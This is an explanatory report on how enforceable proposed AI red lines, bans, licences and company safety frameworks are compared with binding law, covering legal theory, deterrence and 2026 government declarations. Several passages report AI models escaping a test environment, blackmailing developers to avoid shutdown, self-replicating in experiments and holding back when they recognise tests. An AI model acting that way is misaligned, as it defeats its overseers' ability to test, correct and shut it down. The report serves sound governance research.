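# Red lines, bans and licences for advanced AI: how enforceable they are compared with binding regulation

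## What is a red line, and what makes a rule enforceable?

In AI governance, a red line is a limit that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, must never cross, whatever the benefit. The idea comes from arms control and international humanitarian law. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the judgement that some risks are intolerable and that states should prohibit them rather than manage them. Scientists, campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have proposed similar limits for advanced AI. Examples include AI systems that copy themselves without permission, systems that help someone make a biological weapon, police use of live facial recognition, and building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

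These proposals range widely in legal weight, from open letters, company promises, bills and draft treaties to a few laws that carry fines. Whether a red line would hold depends on both what it forbids and what legal force it has. Public debate often merges these two questions and treats red lines as moral appeals, distinct from regulation, although a red line can also be law.

### How developers train a model

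Some of the proposed limits apply to the training of AI models, which has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Both stages run on specialised AI chips, and engineers measure the computation used in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. An NVIDIA H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that peak, so a run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

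A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, gives lawmakers a specific number to put in law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 counts a model as "frontier" above 10^26. But training compute tracks capability only loosely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25. Pretraining loss, another possible measure, tracks how badly the raw model predicts text. It is also incomplete, because, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan points out, it does not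 depend on reinforcement learning at all.

### What a rule can forbid

The most common distinction in the literature is between use and behaviour. Rules about use bind people, while rules about behaviour limit what the system itself does and so fall mainly on whoever designed it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, uses surveillance as an example. EU law restricts how people may use AI to analyse video. A behavioural rule would require that an AI agent never spy through webcams, even when spying would help it fulfil a user's legitimate request.

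Other rules apply earlier. A capability rule forbids a system that could do something dangerous, whether or not it ever does. A development rule forbids work that might produce such a system, such as a training run above a compute threshold, or research in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. The stage at which a rule applies also determines when anyone could notice a breach.

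| The rule forbids | Example | When an enforcer could find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A use | Police scan every face in a public square | Usually once someone has deployed the system |
| A behaviour | An AI agent copies itself to another server | In testing, or when it happens in service |
| A capability | A model can guide a novice through making a pathogen | In tests before release |
| An act of development | A company trains a model above a set number of FLOP | During the work, if anyone can observe it |

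Most existing rules fall in the top row. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, searched the laws, bills, guidance and strategies of nineteen countries and the EU and found 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI. Ninety address a use and 24 a capability. The remaining 13 address a harmful outcome, however it came about, so in practice enforcement has to wait for incident reports and lawsuits. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. The sample leaves out military rules, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Still, the prohibitions it covers mostly address uses, while the international debate on red lines concentrates on capabilities.

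### What force a rule can have

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says, in effect, that no AI system may copy itself without human approval. It was issued in Beijing in 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In that form the limit is an appeal, like the demands of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, and nobody breaks a law by ignoring it.

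A company could promise the same thing. Sixteen AI developers made promises about intolerable risks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but no court or regulator can enforce a voluntary commitment as such. If a legislature enacted the sentence, a public authority could apply it to anyone within its jurisdiction. States could also write it into a treaty, which would bind the states themselves, but most would then need their own laws to bind the companies on their territory.

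Some red lines are already law. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans practices such as social scoring, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act the first law anywhere to draw such lines. But red lines and binding regulation only partly overlap. Most red lines still have no legal force, and much binding regulation bans nothing outright. For example, a law can require a company to report accidents to a regulator without banning it from building anything.

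### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists use a finer scale than "binding or not". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes rules along three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes. Each dimension can vary independently of the others.

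The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The Sherman Act, the foundation of US antitrust law, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade". That phrase could mean almost anything, but courts with strong powers have defined it case by case.

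The Sherman Act is the instructive example for AI because many proposed red lines use terms, such as "superintelligence" or "loss of control", that are at least as open to interpretation as the Act's. Vague wording does limited damage when an independent court can decide what it means. Without such a court, Abbott and colleagues observe, the actors a norm governs usually interpret it themselves. This is the case with a company's own safety policy. The policy may be very detailed, but unless the company has handed the decision to someone else, it still decides what the policy means and whether it has complied.

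Rules can also harden over time. In 1985 states agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer that was binding but mostly encouraged action rather than requiring it. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, with precise obligations, and afterwards a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that AI red lines could take the form of a framework convention, which would leave room for the same progression. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states and firms often prefer softer arrangements, with weaker obligations, looser wording or less delegation. Such arrangements are common where norms are contested and governments guard their sovereignty, and both conditions apply to AI.

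The scale does not measure whether people comply with a rule. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could investigate whether more legalised rules produce more of it. A non-binding declaration, a treaty and a statute can have identical content, and a highly legalised rule can still fail in practice.

### Five conditions for enforceability

To enforce a rule, someone must be able to define a breach, detect it, bring the responsible party under a jurisdiction, punish that party, and stop the breach in time. All five are necessary. Even a clear ban with severe penalties achieves little if nobody can detect the forbidden work, or if the work is detected but takes place in a country that permits it.

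Red lines are hard to define. The essay on the OECD's site recommends identifying what behaviour is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This approach suits self-replication, since copying is an identifiable act, but it suits "power-seeking" badly, because a system that asks for more computing capacity to finish a harmless task is, in a sense, seeking power. Even advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define precisely, as the World Economic Forum piece concedes, because what counts as effective help depends on what the user already knows and intends.

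Wording a red line more precisely can make it a poorer match for the risk it is meant to address. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research. One of them, at a nonprofit, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Compute thresholds are an example. The 10^26 FLOP threshold is exact, but developers have built frontier models with less compute.

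Existing prohibitions give little detail on how breaches would be detected. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the 127 prohibitions they studied do not specify who would notice a breach. Those that name a mechanism usually rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14% of them identify an outside monitor. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no means of detection, a markedly higher share than among conditional bans. This is probably because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing, whereas conditional bans belong to administrative regimes that already have supervisors. These figures describe only what the texts specify, and police or regulators may well find breaches that no clause told them to look for. Unlike a murder, however, a forbidden training run may leave no visible trace outside the company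 that ran it.

Jurisdiction fails in two ways. Most governments have no leading developer in their country and must govern, in the words of Schwab and colleagues, "models built elsewhere, by companies [they] cannot license or tax". A law can also exempt conduct within its own territory. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, nor to systems exclusively for military use. A rule that exempts development can regulate the release of a dangerous model but not its creation.

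### When a penalty deters

The economic account of punishment goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* of 1968. Suppose a breach brings a gain G, and the offender faces a fine F with probability p. If caught, the offender ends up with G − F, and otherwise keeps G. The average result is p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G, which simplifies to G − pF. For an offender who cares only about the average, the breach stops paying when

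p × F > G.

To deter a violation, the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection and punishment must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a certain loss of $100.

Suppose a company has a yearly worldwide turnover of 20 billion, in euros or dollars. A fine of 7% of turnover would cost it 1.4 billion. If the chance of detection and punishment is one in four, the expected penalty is 350 million. That is more than the company would gain from a breach worth 200 million, but far less than it would gain from one worth 1 billion. To deter the larger breach, the chance of detection and punishment would have to be at least 71%. If a breach is worth 2 billion, a tenth of one year's turnover, the fine is too small to deter it even if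 punishment is certain. A lead over competitors in advanced AI could plausibly be worth that much.

Raising the fine can make up for a low chance of detection, as the formula implies, but only within limits. Stigler pointed out that an offender who faces the same extreme penalty for a small offence and a large one has no reason to stop at the small one, and that authorities sometimes punish the innocent, which does more harm as penalties rise. Fines are also limited by what the offender can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a party with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000. It also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If the example company owned 40 billion in assets and risked a catastrophe costing a trillion, it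 would take into account only one twenty-fifth of the harm when making decisions.

In Shavell's model, a party with few assets takes too little care under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes, and below some level of assets it takes none. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so even a party that could not cover the full loss may find full precautions worthwhile. Penalties for skipping a required safeguard can therefore influence companies that penalties for a disaster would not, provided someone can tell whether the safeguard is in place.

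Irreversible harm undermines the condition even more. Deterrence reduces offences to a level that society can tolerate, and Stigler assumes that complete enforcement costs too much. Some remaining offences are tolerable in the case of speeding, where punishing one driver may deter the next. But if a single breach could produce an AI system that humans can no longer control, there may be no later offender to deter, and perhaps no functioning court to impose a fine. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter such behaviour. That slightly overstates the case, since executives who fear prison have some reason to be cautious whatever the stakes. However, penalties cannot guarantee that the breach will never happen, or halt one under way.

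The essay's alternative is to make developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line, as operators of nuclear plants must. By the essay's own account, developers probably could not prove this for many current language models. Applied strictly, the requirement would keep those models off the market. One of the 25 researchers Field interviewed worried that a red line set too early could hamper beneficial work and that one set too late would be useless. Five of the 25 clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds.

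Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic AI risks, the possibility that the responsible party could not pay or would escape suit favours rules beforehand. The first consideration favours liability, because developers understand their own models better than any public authority does, and an authority would need that knowledge to judge safeguards in advance.

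## Which red lines have been proposed, and have governments agreed to any?

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed to address that gap in knowledge by putting the burden of proof on developers. Under their consensus statement for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), developers must "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", whether by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Several larger appeals have followed, and governments began to issue their own texts in 2026.

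### Appeals from scientists and campaigners

The Beijing scientists proposed five red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Under the fifth, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four. Enforcing those four depends on the fifth, because testing reveals little about a system that can hide its abilities.

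The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Denying access is a strong sanction, but it works only if the largest markets agree to apply it, and those include the countries with the most advanced developers. At a later dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, participants added that a red line should take account of both a system's ability to do something and its propensity to do it.

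The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed.

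The text they signed contains no specific red lines. The organisers offer ten examples in an accompanying set of questions and answers, and add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them. Six concern uses:

- AI control of nuclear launches
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pass themselves off as human
- sexual abuse material and the manipulation of children
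- mass persuasion at a level beyond human experts

The other four concern the systems themselves. They would rule out the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

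The organisers envisage enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. By the end of the year, they hoped, either states would initiate a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would start talks on a treaty. This timetable is more modest than the appeal, because even if everything had gone to plan, 2026 would have ended with the start of negotiations and no enforceable agreement.

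In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

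This is the plainest ban in any of the appeals, but it has no enforcement scheme, and nobody is responsible for judging whether its conditions are met. Opinion polls could measure public support once someone had decided what to ask and what majority to require. Scientific consensus would be harder to establish, partly because AI companies employ many of the relevant experts. The ban also concerns the result of training, and an inspector visiting a data centre could not tell from a training run alone whether it would produce superintelligence.

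In December 2025, The Future Society gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London to seek more enforceable wording for red lines. They met in a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the resulting report of February 2026, covers seven areas, from the manipulation of children to military escalation. On loss of control, participants discussed outright bans on models that update their own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) while in operation, and on hidden coded communication between AI systems. They also discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them, and to large financial or cloud computing services.

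An auditor could check a rule on access fairly easily, by examining which accounts and permissions a system has. But AI agents that manage cloud servers are already an ordinary commercial product, so the rule would be costly. It might also fail, since a capable model could persuade a person to obtain the resources for it. The participants raised this problem themselves. They also noted that AI already helps to build better AI, so any limit on self-improvement would fall at an arbitrary point on a continuous scale, and that governments would probably claim exemptions for national security. One of their recommendations was that regulators check whether companies keep to the limits in their own safety policies, which would require no new red line.

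None of these ideas had the full agreement of the participants. The organisers of the Global Call nevertheless report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop since its launch. The campaign convened those workshops, which weakens this evidence of convergence.

By September 2026 the campaigners had narrowed their main demand to one activity. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) until companies can do it safely. The three groups point out that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that is independently verified. An authority with enforcement powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems in internal use. Covering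 internal use matters because automated AI research takes place inside a company, often well before it releases anything. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would prepare an international response to crises, with "appropriate shutdown mechanisms". The statement does not propose a figure for the threshold.

FLI signed it and published harsher demands on the same day. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), FLI's president, Aguirre, called on every country to require licences before development and before release, make executives criminally liable when their systems cause significant harm, halt the development of recursive self-improvement, and exclude from the market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The last demand resembles the Beijing scientists' sanction, but a country could apply it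 alone, without waiting for an international audit.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to a few red lines, nearly all about how AI is used. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The organisers of the Global Call cite both as proof that international red lines are possible. Neither is legally binding, and nobody inspects compliance. Some of the states that adopted the UNESCO recommendation run extensive surveillance systems.

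The campaigners also cite the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024 that binds the states that ratify it. But Article 16 only requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The EU AI Act's prohibitions remain the main international rules that actually ban anything, and they too mostly concern uses.

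Pressure to go further grew in 2026. On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). As an example, Türk said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". OpenAI had already confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more than one laboratory had published evaluations in which models behaved like blackmailers. A law in Türk's words would therefore apply to existing models as soon as it took effect, and regulators would have to decide whether a developer could repair such a model or must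 withdraw it.

Two weeks later the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed a statement that Finland's president posted as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It called on companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement named no thresholds, and the response it proposed to crossing one was a meeting of states. The initial signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), a response by FLI's policy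 director, demanded immediate limits.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed this one alongside governments. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

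That promise is the closest the declaration comes to a red line, because a developer that trained a model with no way to stop it would break the promise, though it would face no penalty. All signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this commitment has no effect where an authority has no such standards.

Published versions of the Paris declaration differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among its urgent priorities, but the Canadian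 version does not mention it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). An agreement would then come by the end of 2027, a year later than the campaigners wanted.

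Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. To enforce that principle, someone would have to decide which systems violate it.

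Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body monitors the financial system and coordinates national regulators, but its decisions are not binding. A similar board for technology could help governments agree on thresholds and share information about enforcement. Any ban would still need national law.

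The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, have not signed the joint texts. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN in September 2026, according to Aguirre. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. China has been more open to international institutions, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their summit in 2026, according to the organisers of the Global Call. The organisers also count Vice President JD Vance among supporters of binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's position, or with Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which warned against excessive regulation.

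As the campaign's deadline arrives, the government texts of 2026 contain duties to test, disclose and consult, but they do not ban any AI system or line of research.

### Are the calls too vague to enforce?

Critics of the Global Call argue that its examples don't qualify as red lines. A red line is normally a threshold that people can see someone cross, and that triggers a drastic response. "Facilitating" the development of weapons of mass destruction has no such threshold, because help comes in degrees. The campaign itself notes that leading companies rate their newest models as a medium to high risk for biological misuse. Developers have already crossed the line if "facilitating" is read strictly, but they may be some distance from it on a more lenient reading.

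The critics add that the wording would fit almost any policy. A ban on AI systems that threaten a substantial share of jobs could be worded the same way, and many signatories would presumably oppose it. Hundreds of people can sign such a text without agreeing on what it would prohibit, and their disagreement appears only when someone drafts the rule.

The organisers reply that political agreement should come first and scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions afterwards. A treaty could state a prohibition in general terms and leave a technical body to set the thresholds and revise them as the science changes. On this view, a threshold does not have to mark a natural boundary, as long as it is the same for everyone. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants, for example, choose a tolerable probability of disaster, and they could have picked a number ten times higher or lower.

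Law often works this way, as with the Sherman Act, but no international body has the authority over AI that American courts have over antitrust. The comparison with aviation also has a weakness. Engineers can use tests of parts and long service records to estimate how often an aircraft system will fail, but nobody has an equivalent method for estimating the chance that a new AI model will escape control. A numerical limit on that chance would therefore be precise but hard to apply.

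Governments have also tried the organisers' sequence. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, 27 countries and the EU committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation. More than two years later, the Paris Call still had no shared limits. A likely obstacle is that a precise line makes clear exactly what each government and company would have to give up. A lack of possible wording is less likely to be the main reason, because governments could have adopted or debated existing definitions. For example, the critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 include a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

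The calls are therefore too vague to enforce as written. This does not show that the lines are impossible to define, and some are far easier to define than others.

### Turning "no autonomous self-replication" into a rule

Self-replication is among the easier cases, and it is also urgent. The Global Call cites a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which experts forecast that AI systems could become able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. But a drafter would have to settle at least four points before anyone could enforce a ban.

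| What must be decided | A rule that forbids less | A rule that forbids more |
|---|---|---|
| What is a copy? | The same model weights running on another machine | Any new AI system of similar or greater ability |
| What is human approval? | A general instruction, such as "keep this service running" | Consent to each copy and to where it will run |
| Is the ability enough for a breach? | No, the system must copy itself in service | Yes, if it succeeds in a test |
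| Who is responsible? | The developer | Also the operator, and anyone who modifies a downloadable model |

These choices can determine whether a model has crossed a red line. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two openly available models software tools and access to the computer they were running on. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that one model created a working, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers had told the models to replicate, and the copies stayed on the same computer. Both models would therefore violate a rule against the ability to replicate, but not a rule against unapproved copying onto someone else's computer.

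The two main appeals set different conditions for an AI system copying itself. The Global Call example requires human authorisation. The IDAIS statement requires human approval "and assistance", so a system that could complete the whole process alone would breach the line even if it always asked first. The IDAIS version is safer, but it would rule out many useful agents, since they routinely install and start software on new servers.

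A definition of "copy" can easily be too broad or too narrow. Companies now run teams of agents in which one instance of a model starts others, and a rule that counted every new instance as a copy would ban this practice. A rule that covered only copied weights would miss an agent that rents a server, installs its own instructions there and keeps using the original model over the internet. The developer could cut off that agent by closing its account, so there is reason to consider it less dangerous than a model that has copied its weights to a server outside the developer's control.

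A workable rule might bar developers from releasing a model, or running it internally with internet access, if it copies itself in an approved test without a person having consented to that copy. To count as copying itself, the model would have to obtain its own weights, install them on a machine outside a list of authorised ones, and get the copy to complete a standard task. Because the rule covers a capability and applies before release, an authority could enforce it without waiting for a model to escape. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, already breaks replication into similar steps: obtaining money and computing power, extracting the weights, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running.

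The authority would then have to decide how many attempts to run and how many successes to tolerate. Suppose a model has a probability p of copying itself on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. If testers see none, they can rule out with 95% confidence any value of p for which that chance falls below 5%, which means any p above roughly

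p = 3 / n.

If a model never copies itself in 300 test attempts, the true rate of copying could still be as high as 1%. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a copy to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. Even that may not be enough for a popular model. If its agents had 10 million opportunities to copy themselves every day, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about 100 copies a day.

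The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Participants at the Athens Roundtable doubted the second assumption, because a model that recognises a test can hold back. Testers can reduce this problem by telling the model to replicate itself and helping it do so, which measures whether it can replicate rather than whether it would do so unprompted. If the model fails even with that help, the result is reassuring. If it succeeds, the authority must decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough to permit release anyway, and that discretion makes the absolute ban more like a licence.

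Downloadable models need a separate provision because anyone can copy their weights, remove their safeguards and connect them to new tools. A model could pass the test and a modified version could fail it soon afterwards. The drafter must either require such models to be tested in their most dangerous modified form, which might keep the most capable ones off the market, or place the duty on whoever modifies them, which requires an enforcer to find that person.

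Both appeals put self-improvement in the same red line as copying, but requiring human approval is a much weaker safeguard against self-improvement. A company could meet the requirement by approving a research programme in which AI systems design, train and test a successor while people do almost none of the work. Requiring human "assistance" as well would help only if the rule specified how much. The September 2026 statement avoids this loophole by asking for a limit on recursive self-improvement whether or not the company has approved it. A drafter would then need to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI development, a problem Jackson addresses in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* for the Institute for Security and Technology. Counting the share of code that AI writes would be simple, but a company can automate most of its programming while people still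 choose the experiments. Measuring how much faster research proceeds would track the risk more closely, but an authority would need the company's internal records to do it.

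## Do AI companies keep the limits they set themselves?

Several AI companies have set limits on their own work without waiting for a law. These voluntary red lines usually have three parts. The first is a capability threshold, an ability that triggers special rules, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The second is testing during and after training to estimate whether a model has reached the threshold. The third is a promised response if it has, which may be tighter security for the model's weights, filters on what users can obtain, a delayed release or a halt to development. Companies publish these rules as safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

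Anthropic applied its policy to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Up to that point the policy worked as designed, because Anthropic treated doubt about the test results as a reason for caution. But Anthropic was responsible both for running the classifiers and for checking that they ran. A blog review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, and lowered its earlier assessment of its chemical and biological safeguards as a result.

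### The promise made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 turned this structure into a joint promise. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The twenty include OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

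On paper this is a red line that covers development as well as release, but the company chooses the threshold, designs the test and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The signatories also agreed to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". A company can therefore keep its commitment without ever having to stop, as long as it always judges its own safeguards to be sufficient.

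Outsiders could easily check one of the signatories' promises, which was to publish their frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a published framework in September 2024. More than a year later, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had not published one.

### How companies have scored

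Where frameworks exist, their wording often makes compliance impossible to judge. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published after the Seoul summit against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, concede that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But they also calculated that a company would reach 54% by adopting all the best practices already in use among its competitors. The scores measure the quality of the documents, not how companies behave. The researchers could not tell whether companies had kept their commitments, because the commitments were too vague.

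An earlier set of promises had the same weakness. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading companies to make commitments that included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people identify AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a rubric based on what they had made public. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, each scored at least 60%. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments or report on them to the public, so a company with a low score may have done more than it made public. More than two years after the first companies signed, it was still highly uncertain what most of them had done.

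The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, and seven experts graded each company from A to F in each domain.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall grade in Winter 2025 |
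|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not graded |

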